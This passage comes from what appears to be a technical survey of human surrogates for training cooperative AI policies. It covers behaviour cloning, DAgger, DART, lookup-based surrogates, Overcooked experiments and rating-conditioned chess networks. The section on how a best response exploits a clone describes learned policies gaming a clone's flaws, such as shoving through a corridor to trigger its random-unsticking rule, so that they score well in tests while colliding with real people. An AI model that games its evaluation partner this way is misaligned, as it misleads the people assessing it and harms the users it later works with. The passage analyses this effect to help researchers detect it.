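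Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares the clone with the demonstrator in the same environment, and the clone's environment includes the teammate. Cloning the whole team doesn't remove the older problem of quadratic growth in error either. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) clones all the players' joint actions and finds the same growth.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) analyses what happens when one player departs from the recorded way of playing. Its guarantee for cloning depends on how often such a departure would lead to a situation, divided by how often that situation appears in the recordings. If a lane is blocked in one of every 1,000 recorded steps but in one of every 10 steps with the new teammate, the ratio is 100 and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. The clone's prediction error on fresh recordings of human pairs would barely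 reflect the problem, because those recordings rarely include a blocked lane.

Reinforcement learning widens the gap between the recorded play and the situations the clone meets. A policy acts almost at random at the start of training and keeps trying unusual actions as it learns. The clone therefore meets situations that no human pair would produce, and these situations change as the policy changes.

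### Asking people what they would have done

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects human answers in the situations that the clone itself reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced it in their 2010 paper. It works as follows:

1. A person plays, and the researcher fits a clone to the recording.
2. The clone plays. The person may take the controls for a share of the steps, which stops an early clone from spending the whole episode lost.
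3. For every situation that came up, the person gives the action they would have taken.
4. The researcher adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new clone.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the researcher keeps the clone that does best in a validation test.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 answers. After 5 rounds the clone almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The Mario clones learned to get unstuck because later rounds included answers for moments when Mario stood against an obstacle.

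Ross and colleagues show that, with enough rounds, DAgger falls short of the demonstrator's performance by about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the error that remains in the situations the clones reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the demonstrator plays from then on. When recovery is quick, $u$ is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, and DAgger then loses its advantage over ordinary cloning.

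Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, point out that giving corrections with this method is tedious, that a real robot may enter dangerous states while an early clone controls it, and that refitting after every round is slow. A surrogate raises a further problem because it should reproduce the person's mistakes as well as their good moves, and someone judging a situation they aren't controlling may choose a better or worse action than they would have during play. The corrections also go out of date as the learned teammate changes.

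People who play alongside the learned policies react to the team as it really behaves, which avoids artificial answers. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, in which one person controls each member of a team in turn while the others run their current policies. After each round, every policy is updated from the actions the person took in its place. In the original work, 30 to 50 demonstrations per agent were enough for good performance. The method was designed to train the whole team from one demonstrator, but a researcher building a surrogate could adapt it by recording people as they play with early versions of the learned policy.

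### Disturbing the player during recording

Laskey and colleagues' method, DART, keeps the person in control but adds random disturbances to their commands while they demonstrate. If the player steers straight and the noise turns the tank slightly left, the player has to correct it, and the recording then contains an example of recovery. The clone learns from the player's commands without the noise.

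The amount of noise should match the errors that the finished clone will make, but these aren't known in advance, so DART estimates them in stages. The researcher records some demonstrations, fits a clone, and measures how far its commands differ from the person's. The researcher then adds noise to the next batch with the same pattern as those differences, scaled to a guess at the final clone's total error. Suppose the average squared error is 0.04 for steering and 0.01 for speed, and the researcher expects the final error to be three times as large. The new noise then has variances of 0.12 and 0.03, or typical disturbances of about 0.35 and 0.17. After recording this batch, the researcher refits the clone on all the demonstrations and repeats the process if necessary.

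To test DART with people, Laskey and colleagues had four supervisors with robotics experience teach a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each recorded 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more for each method. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 79% for DART with the scaling factor of three and 72% with a factor of six. The researchers suggest that the larger noise may have been too much for the supervisors. The gain of 30 percentage points from the same number of demonstrations is substantial, although four people is a small sample.

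Rivera and colleagues cite this paper for the cloned surrogates in TanksWorld. They don't say whether they added noise to their own recordings, so the citation alone isn't evidence that their clones can recover from mistakes.

DART has a drawback for copying people of different ability. Its theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the demonstrator acts, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for people. Noise in the controls may make a beginner who can barely steer drive even worse but hardly affect an expert, so the clones would exaggerate the difference in skill. The noise also simulates the clone's own errors, so it does little to prepare the clone for an ally who drives across its lane.

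### A surrogate that looks up what people did

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built a surrogate without fitting a predictive policy. In their task, a person moves a robot arm by remote control to mesh gears, thread a nut or insert a peg, with less than a millimetre of clearance. A learned policy, the copilot, receives the person's command and adds a small correction before the robot moves. Reinforcement learning trains the copilot in simulation, where the surrogate gives the commands.

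The surrogate is a store of recorded commands from less than five minutes of real operation. At 15 commands a second, that is at most 4,500. To choose what to do, it follows a k-nearest-neighbour rule:

1. It finds the $k$ recorded commands closest to the current one, using a weighted sum of the differences in the hand's position, its rotation and the opening of the gripper. Sha and colleagues set the weights to those that best predict the recordings.
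2. It picks one of the $k$ at random, with closer ones more likely.
3. It replays between 5 and 15 consecutive commands from that point in the recording.
4. It adds noise that fades in and out, to cover situations slightly outside the recordings.

The surrogate retrieves recorded actions because the copilot, as it explores, pushes the arm into places where the person never took it. A fitted clone has to extrapolate there and may output a command that no person would give. The lookup returns commands that someone gave, apart from the added noise. It also picks one neighbour instead of averaging several, so it doesn't blend two routes round an obstacle, and replaying several commands in a row keeps it from switching between routes at every step. A retrieved command can still be wrong for the situation if even the nearest recording is far away.

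The recordings can include failed attempts because the surrogate only has to behave like the person the copilot will help. A clone meant to do the task by itself, though, would learn bad habits from those failures. If the recordings contained only successes, the copilot would get less practice with the misalignments and poor grasps it is meant to correct.

Sha and colleagues compared it with a diffusion clone. They took less than five minutes of recordings per task, expanded them to 2,000 episodes by shifting and rotating them, and fitted the clone to the result. They trained one copilot with each surrogate and tested both copilots with several pilots, in 1,000 simulated trials each. The scores below measure progress, and a score of 1 means the task is complete. For the gear and the peg, each 0.1 below 1 means 1.5 centimetres left to move.

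| Pilot in the test | Copilot | Gear | Peg | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion clone | None | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion clone | Trained with the clone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion clone | Trained with the lookup | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Lookup | None | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Lookup | Trained with the clone | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Lookup | Trained with the lookup | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
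| Near-expert | None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Near-expert | Trained with the lookup | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The copilot trained with the clone made even that clone perform worse. Sha and colleagues think the clone broke down when the copilot explored, so training rarely produced a success to learn from. The copilot trained with the lookup helped both surrogates on every task. But help that suits a weak pilot can hinder a strong one. With a near-expert pilot, the same copilot still helped on the nut task but lowered the score on the peg task from 0.99 to 0.93.

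They then tested the copilot with 16 people. Twelve novices worked on the gear or the peg, and four experienced operators worked on the nut. Compared with direct control, the copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% on the nut. On the gear, novices also did better with this copilot than with the one trained with the clone. The study counted dropped objects and excessive force as the same kind of failure, so it doesn't show whether the copilot reduced harmful contact. All participants were male students aged 20 to 30, and they knew in each trial whether they had help.

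The surrogate assumes that people act the same way with a copilot as without one, which Sha and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation. The assumption was unlikely to hold because they told participants to concentrate on large movements and leave the fine alignment to the copilot, whereas the people in the original recordings had to do both.

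## Training a policy with a cloned teammate

Researchers who train a policy with a clone usually freeze the clone first, so that its parameters stay as the recordings left them. If reinforcement learning could adjust the clone too, the clone would become a more convenient partner and a worse copy of the person. Like any fixed partner, the frozen clone is then part of the learned policy's environment. When the learned policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the clone $\hat\pi_H$ takes action $b$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

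$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \hat\pi_H(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $T$ is the transition function of the original two-player task. If the clone stands in a doorway 70% of the time, the policy simply faces a doorway with a 70% chance of an obstacle in it. Only one agent is left to train, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response to the clone.

Most research on this procedure goes back to the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, whose cooking game became the field's standard test.

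### The game and its five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues wrote a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. The game has no separate count of harm, and cooks who collide only lose time.

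The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them playing for about 1,200 steps in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult | Games kept | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a different job within easy reach | 17 | 280 |
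| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they circle the same way | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round it | 15 | 180 |

Carroll and colleagues discarded games that scored below a cut-off, set at roughly what one person could have earned alone. In Forced Coordination one person alone earns nothing, so the cut-off there must rest on some other judgement. The standard wasn't demanding, since a score of 220 in 1,200 steps is 11 soups, or about one every 109 steps. But it removed the weakest pairs from the data, so a policy trained with the clones got no practice with such players.

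### Two clones per kitchen

Carroll and colleagues split each kitchen's games between the training clone and the held-out proxy, so each clone learned from only about eight pairs of people. Because they had so little data, they gave the clones 64 hand-chosen features instead of the whole grid. These included the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each state of readiness. A small neural network turned the features into a probability for each of the six actions.

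The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other over and over. The researchers therefore made a clone take a random action whenever it had been in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, this changed little else about how the clones played.

For each half of the data, the researchers trained five clones from different random starting points and picked one by hand. They chose a proxy, the clone that stood in for a real partner in the simulated test, that scored slightly higher than the training clone. Clones usually play a little worse than the people they copy, so a real partner should be a little better than the training clone. This choice is reasonable for predicting an average score, but it meant that the simulated test never paired the policy with anyone less skilled than its training partner.

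When two copies of a clone played together, most of the clones did about as well as an average human pair in the first three kitchens. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### From self-play to the clone

The learned policy took the full grid as input and was trained with proximal policy optimisation. In most kitchens, a policy trained with a competent clone from the beginning never learned to cook and let the clone earn the reward.

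Suppose the clone earns 100 points alone, and a skilled pair would earn 180. The policy gets 100 by standing in a corner, but only 80 if its first clumsy attempts to help block the clone's path and the pair delivers one fewer soup. Every small change towards helping lowers the reward, so training may leave the policy in the corner.

Carroll and colleagues avoided much of this by starting with self-play, where an idle policy has an idle partner, and then gradually shifting to the clone. In Cramped Room, the policy trained only with itself for the first 500,000 steps, and the share of self-play then fell steadily to zero by step 3 million. Forced Coordination needed no such start, because the clone could not get any reward there without help. In all the kitchens, the policy also received small rewards for useful actions, such as putting an onion in a pot, which also shrank to zero during training.

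### Results with the held-out proxy

The comparison included policies trained in self-play and policies from population-based training, in which three policies trained with one another and the algorithm periodically replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. The researchers also tested the training clone itself as a player. Every policy played 400-step games with the held-out proxy.

Policies from self-play and population-based training scored very well with partners trained the same way, but when paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the clone's performance. The policy trained with the clone did better than both, though not as well as a policy trained with the proxy itself. The gap between those last two policies measures how much performance was lost because the clone differed from the proxy.

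This result is better supported in the first three kitchens, where the proxy was a plausible stand-in for a person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit the proxy was a poor player, so a high score there mostly shows that a policy can work with a poor clone. Oddly, in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play policy did better with the proxy than with a copy of itself, which suggests that the other cook's job was hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

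An experiment with a planning program showed more clearly how much can depend on the exact partner. The program searched for near-optimal moves given a model of the other cook, and was fast enough for only two kitchens. It did well with the proxy when its model was the proxy itself. But when its model was the training clone, which came from the same pool of players, the program and the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both always took their most probable action, so neither could escape the loop by chance.

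### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each of them with one type of policy in all five kitchens. The type of policy had a significant effect on the score ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). After correction for multiple comparisons, the policy trained with the clone scored significantly higher than those trained by self-play ($p = .01$) and population-based training ($p < .01$). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the others. In some cases, a person paired with it also scored significantly more than two people playing together.

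The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the behaviour of the self-play policies, which the proxy couldn't do. The two sets of results also come from slightly different policies, because they improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

The result depends partly on which games count. The researchers removed 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the game ended early, and others because the person was more interested in getting in the AI's way than in cooking. With the uncooperative games put back, the advantage over population-based training remained, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = .06$). The paper reports $p < .01$ for the overall effect on this larger set, but its $F(2,250) = 4.10$ corresponds to about .018, which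 is weaker but still significant at the .05 level. Removing the uncooperative games makes sense for measuring how well a policy helps someone who wants to cook, but the people who tried to find out where the AI would break are some of the most informative participants for judging safety.

The policies also behaved differently. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play policy used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one, whereas the policy trained with the clone used both pots. In Coordination Ring, self-play policies usually acted as if everyone would circle in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The clone-trained policy often followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

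### Weak clones and idle policies

Carroll and colleagues attribute the lack of gains in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clones, which modelled people poorly there. A policy that has learned to expect a clumsy partner may do work that a real person would have done, or fail to use their help.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) also reports a problem with Overcooked clones, which stayed in one place most of the time when fitted to a small set of human games. Some of that may be faithful copying. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that people playing the game rarely moved compared with the partners self-play policies train with. A clone that stands still could therefore be copying a person who is thinking, or it could have failed to learn what to do next, and its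 score alone doesn't show which.

In one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was good but reinforcement learning worked poorly, and the resulting policy left most of the hard work to its partner. Such a policy can still earn a respectable score with a capable clone. But if the partner makes nearly all the soup, a partner who works at half the speed will nearly halve the team's score. Testing the policy with a proxy as skilled as the clone would not reveal this dependence on the partner's skill.

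### How a best response exploits a clone

The recordings don't constrain a clone's behaviour in situations that no recorded player reached. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it searches for whatever earns reward, including in those situations.

Write the return with the clone as the return with the real person plus an error:

$$U(\pi_A, \hat\pi_H) = U(\pi_A, \pi_H) + e(\pi_A)$$

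Training maximises the left-hand side, so it favours policies for which the error $e$ is large and positive. Suppose one policy stays within familiar situations and earns 100 points with both the clone and a person. Another steers the game into a situation absent from the recorded data, where the clone happens to keep handing over plates but a person gets confused. This policy earns 140 points with the clone and 60 with the person. Training selects the second policy, even though the first would earn 40 points more with a person.

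The rule for unsticking clones could create an incentive of this kind. The policy and the clone might meet face to face in a corridor one square wide. After three steps without moving, the clone begins to act at random. One of its six actions moves it back out of the way, so this takes another six steps on average. The policy can therefore clear the corridor by pushing forward for about nine steps, which is better than any longer detour.

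Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in Coordination Ring. When the policy was carrying a plate to fetch soup, it kept to the shorter route even with a person in the way. They describe this as taking the lead, and it may be sensible, since the cook with the more urgent job should perhaps go first. But the unsticking rule would also reward this behaviour, and they didn't trace the cause. The held-out proxy followed the same rule, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would pass the proxy test but walk into people in a real kitchen.

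The researchers acknowledged the general problem and suggested periodically collecting new games between people and the current policy, then refitting the clone. This applies DAgger's approach to a teammate. They also suggested training with several human models at once. These need not each be accurate if together they cover the ways people play.

### Would a noisy partner do as well?

A clone is more human-like than a self-play partner, but it is also more random. Carroll and colleagues considered whether the randomness alone could explain the benefit of training with a clone, since it takes the policy into a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. First, population-based training should also make a policy more robust, but the policies it produced did badly with people. Second, the planner that assumed an optimal partner did badly with the proxy, even though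 it could compute a plan from any situation.

Neither reason is conclusive. The population had only three members, which Strouse and colleagues suspect was too few to keep it varied. Their own population of 32 policies that trained together did significantly better than self-play. The planner shows that being able to act in every situation isn't enough, but noise in training may also teach a policy not to rely on its partner, which the planner never learned.

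Training with a noisy partner can make a policy cautious without any human data, but the right amount of noise depends on the person the policy will play with. In the shared-payoff tree described earlier, going left earned $8 - 7p$ and going right earned $7 - 4p$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner errs. Suppose the training partner plays perfectly except that, with probability $\epsilon$, it picks one of its two moves at random. It then errs with probability $\epsilon/2$. At $\epsilon = 0.8$ it errs 40% of the time, and the policy learns to go right. That is the better choice with a person who errs half the time, but going left earns more with a person who errs one time in five.

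*An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces E3T, which trains a policy with a copy of itself that acts at random with probability $\epsilon$. E3T also trains a network to predict the partner's next action. Paired with cloned proxies, E3T averaged 114 points across the five kitchens, compared with 66 for self-play. The prediction network accounts for some of that gain, but in a separate test with AI partners, the noise alone beat self-play in four of the five kitchens. In a three-player football game, policies from separate self-play runs scored a goal together in 7% of attempts, and adding noise to training raised this to 49%.

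More noise wasn't always better. In Coordination Ring, $\epsilon = 0.3$ worked best with AI partners and 0.5 with the clone. In Forced Coordination, where each cook depends completely on the other, zero worked best. The main experiments with clones used zero in Forced Coordination and 0.5 everywhere else. Those values match what worked with the clones, so human recordings may have influenced the training indirectly, even though no clone took part in it.

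Carroll and colleagues had also proposed testing a single policy trained on many different kitchens. Self-play might then suffice, because a policy that has to cope with any kitchen can't rely on habits that suit only one. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of this test in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained policies by self-play on a vast range of generated kitchens, leaving out the original five, and tested them with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. These policies beat ordinary self-play policies that had trained in the test kitchens. They scored less than E3T, but they collided with people least often and people rated them as better partners. This supports the guess that variety can recover much of what self-play loses. The comparison had no clone-trained policy, though, so it doesn't show whether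 variety recovers all that a clone would provide.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of varied situations more carefully. For each kitchen, they trained ten policies separately and saved situations that arose when different policies played together. Each policy then continued self-play from those situations. The policies never trained with one another, so they had no chance to develop shared conventions.

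| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with another policy | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with another policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

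In the three kitchens where separately trained policies had trouble working together, varying the starting situations removed 40% to 87% of the gap. Gessler and colleagues concluded that poor coverage of situations causes most coordination failures in Overcooked. Their result is good evidence for the rival explanation, at least when both partners are AI.

This doesn't carry over directly to people. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play policies already worked almost perfectly with one another, which left little room for better coverage to help. Yet Gessler and colleagues found that people could easily disrupt the policies Carroll's team had put online by leaving plates on several counters in that kitchen. The policies stood in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. They included the clone-trained policy, so training with a clone hadn't prevented these failures.

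None of these studies compared a clone with an artificial partner that has the same skill and randomness but doesn't resemble a person, which would directly test whether the resemblance matters. On present evidence, Carroll and colleagues were right that training with a cloned partner works better than plain self-play, but their results don't establish that the partner has to be human-like.

### Training without human data

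The strongest challenge to clone training came from Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind. They rebuilt the cooking game, repeated the clone method, and compared it with a policy trained with a population of 32 self-play partners, each saved at three stages of its training. In games with 114 people, the clone-trained policy again beat self-play, an independent replication of the earlier result. But the population-trained policy delivered significantly more soups than the clone-trained policy, and people preferred it. It even did better when paired with a held-out human clone.

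The comparison put the clone method at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and split them between the training clone and the proxy. They found that their clones performed comparably to Carroll and colleagues' clones, with the same two weak kitchens and no need for the unsticking rule. The larger imbalance is that one policy trained with a single clone while the other trained with 96 partners, counting each training stage separately. The experiment shows that training with a varied artificial population works better than training with one clone. Human data could still be useful, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining them with such a population.

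The policy trained with a single clone did better in another of their comparisons. It delivered about as many soups with people as policies from the group of 32 that had trained together, and people significantly preferred it.

However, the clone-trained policy did badly with untrained networks as partners. This test is extreme, because untrained networks are less capable than any human beginner. Still, the result fits what we would expect, given the score cut-offs, from a method whose only training partner is moderately skilled.

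Strouse and colleagues trained their policies "without human data", but they still used a human clone to help select them. They tested candidate policies with the clone and other partners, then used the results to decide which ones to try with people.

### Where the method stands

By 2026, Overcooked researchers had mostly switched from training with human clones to testing with them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). Their method trains a population of self-play policies on many generated kitchens, then trains a new policy with that population across the same range of kitchens. In tests with 73 people in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens, the new policy scored higher than five earlier methods. None of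 the methods trained with a human clone, and the study used clones only as test partners.

Other recent papers follow the same pattern. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses a human proxy for evaluation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes, for comparison, methods that build their training partners from self-play, extra randomness or both. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses training data from simulated populations. E3T was the best of the rival methods in that paper.

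A few researchers still train with clones. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) used Carroll's clones in the three kitchens where the clones play well, and added rewards for exploring rare actions. They report about 20% more reward than competing methods in simulation. They argue that a policy adapted to people in general can't be the best one for a particular person or group, so it is worth modelling those people. This is true in principle, but the benefit depends on an accurate model, and they avoided the two kitchens where the clones are inaccurate. Outside Overcooked, the robot-arm copilot described earlier trained with recorded human commands and later helped real operators.

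Human data are hardest to replace when people want something that the reward function leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of the game with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, but a policy trained with a varied population of self-play partners adds onions anyway and ruins the order. Those partners varied in habits and skill, but all were trained to maximise the same reward, and onion soup was the best way to earn it. The paper adds partners with different preferences, including some that lower the score. Recordings of people who avoid onions would supply such a partner directly, unless the researchers discarded those games for their low scores.

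## Building surrogates of different skill

Carroll and colleagues left out their lowest-scoring games when training their clones, but including them would not have given a policy practice with a really poor player. A clone trained on good and bad players together does not imitate any one of them, and its skill depends heavily on how the researcher uses its predictions to choose moves.

### One clone, no particular skill

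A network trained to copy chess players can become better than them, and chess ratings make the difference easy to measure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess website, using only players rated up to 1000. When the network nearly always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1500, far above anyone it had copied. A network trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500.

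If $k$ players supply equal shares of the data, a perfectly fitted clone gives each action the average of their probabilities:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

A clone that draws its moves at random from this average earns the average of the players' rewards in the same situations, so it can't beat the best of them. A clone that always chooses the most probable move works more like a vote, because it plays the move the players choose most often. Suppose every player makes the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. The clone that draws at random is also right 40% of the time, but the one that chooses the most probable move is always right because no single wrong move is as common as the right one.

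A setting called temperature, $\tau$, covers the range in between. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the right move has a probability of 40% at $\tau = 1$, 57% at $\tau = 0.5$ and nearly 100% when $\tau$ is close to zero. One clone can therefore play at many strengths. But a low temperature only removes mistakes that the players disagree on. If most of them make the same mistake, the clone will make it every time. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did, and the researchers link such failures to a lack of variety in the data.

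Clones can also be weaker than the people they imitate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that this has happened in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. Researchers therefore have to measure a clone's skill separately rather than infer it from the skill of the people recorded.

### Random actions and slow reactions

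The cheapest way to weaken a policy is to replace some of its actions with random ones. This varies how often a teammate errs, but it treats each error as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people's errors are mostly habits. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the shortest, and takes route A four days running. The standard noise model, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes a sequence of actions with return $R$ more likely the higher its return:

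$$p(\text{sequence}) \propto e^{\beta R}$$

A player with a high $\beta$ is nearly perfect, and one with $\beta = 0$ acts at random. If the model is already given the person's goal, the four days do not change its forecast, so it still predicts route B on the fifth. In some environments, this model predicted people's actions no better than chance.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same rule to whole policies, with $p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. A neural network receives the situation and a list of random numbers. The list stays fixed for each simulated person, so that person keeps the same habits. Given less than three minutes of someone's Overcooked play, the model predicted that person's actions about as well as a behaviour-cloned model, without using any earlier human recordings.

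Whether teammates differ consistently or only behave randomly matters to a learned policy with a memory. Suppose teammates block a doorway on 20% of occasions. If every teammate does so at random, past behaviour doesn't help predict the next occasion. If one teammate in five always blocks the doorway and the others never do, the average is the same, but one observation shows which kind of teammate is present. Training only with random noise doesn't reward a policy for using that observation.

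Delay is a more realistic handicap. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes 45 surrogates with human-like limits, built for a game in which two players land a spacecraft together. The surrogate fires the side thrusters and the learned policy fires the main engine. Each surrogate takes on average 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it observes and 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, then waits another 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can act again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers drew different limits for each surrogate and trained it under those limits, so it learned to play as well as the limits allowed.

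Twenty people who were new to the game then flew the craft alone, as did surrogates with and without the limits.

| Measure | People | Surrogates with limits | Surrogates without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press (ms) | 562 | 353 | 98 |
| Time to correct a tilt (ms) | 286 | 131 | 146 |
| Share of time with no control pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |

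Across 22 such measures, the surrogates with limits were closer to people than those without, at a distance of 4.12 rather than 7.41, but two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart. The limits made the surrogates' key presses much more like people's, but people still took twice as long as the surrogates to correct a tilt. A likely reason is that the beginners were also working out what to do, which a reaction delay does not represent. People also varied much more than the surrogates in how long they held down the main engine.

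As teammates, though, the surrogates with limits varied widely. For every type of learned policy that Simmons and colleagues tested, these surrogates' scores had a standard deviation above 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 for surrogates made in other ways. Delay can therefore produce a wide range of skill, although some of the spread may come from surrogates that never learned the game properly. The results are only total scores, which include a 100-point penalty for a crash, so they don't show how often the weaker surrogates caused crashes.

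### Clones for players of a known rating

When players have ratings, researchers can group recordings by rating and train a separate clone on each group. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine chess networks. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks play the move they predict is most likely, without searching ahead, because search made their predictions of human moves less accurate.

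Each network was most accurate for players close to its own rating band, usually one band higher. The 1100 network correctly predicted 50.8% of moves by players in the 1200 band, while the 1900 network predicted 46% of those by players in the 1100 band. So matching the network to the player's rating improves accuracy, but only by a few percentage points. Any two of the Maia networks compared chose the same move 65% to 79% of the time, which suggests that players of different strength make the same move in most positions.

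*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. The latest version, Maia-3, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. It represents a rating of $k$ as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

A rating of 1500 is therefore 70% weak and 30% strong, and a researcher can choose any value in between. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, which helps because people follow plans. In one test, it correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. *Matilda* (2026), a study of human-like chess search, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves and mentions a similar network for Go that also takes the player's strength as an input.

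A surrogate's skill may still differ from the rating it is labelled with. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the Maia network trained on players rated about 1100 was itself rated 1487 in fast games on Lichess. The average rating on the site was 1525 when McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected their data. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) uses the 1100 network as a stand-in for weaker players and places players of that rating at about the 20th percentile. If the online rating is a fair guide, this surrogate is closer to an average player. The cause is probably the vote described above, which removes careless mistakes that players don't share.

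*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside Maia-2 when a researcher lowers its rating setting. It uses positions where the network makes a serious mistake at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. At ratings below 1200, retraining only the final layer, which turns that activity into a choice of move, raised the share of these positions where the network found the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%.

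The network thus encodes the threat but still makes the beginner's mistake, whereas a real beginner may not have noticed the threat. This difference is harmless as long as the surrogate's moves match those of beginners, but the evidence that they match comes from ordinary games. If a learned teammate creates situations that beginners rarely meet, the surrogate may respond with knowledge that a beginner lacks. Jiao and colleagues did not test this, and it would be hard to test in chess without teammates.

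Few team tasks have enough data for this approach. Each Maia network learned from 12 million games, whereas Carroll and colleagues had only 12 to 17 games per kitchen. A chess rating is also based on one person's results against many opponents. In a team game, each result depends on a partner as well, so a researcher would need to record people with many partners before sorting them by skill. Guessing a player's skill group from a short stretch of play is unreliable even in chess. With seven skill groups, *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) identified the right one at most 31.7% of the time from the first 16 half-moves of a game, compared with 14% by chance.

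### Fictitious Co-Play: early and late copies of a policy

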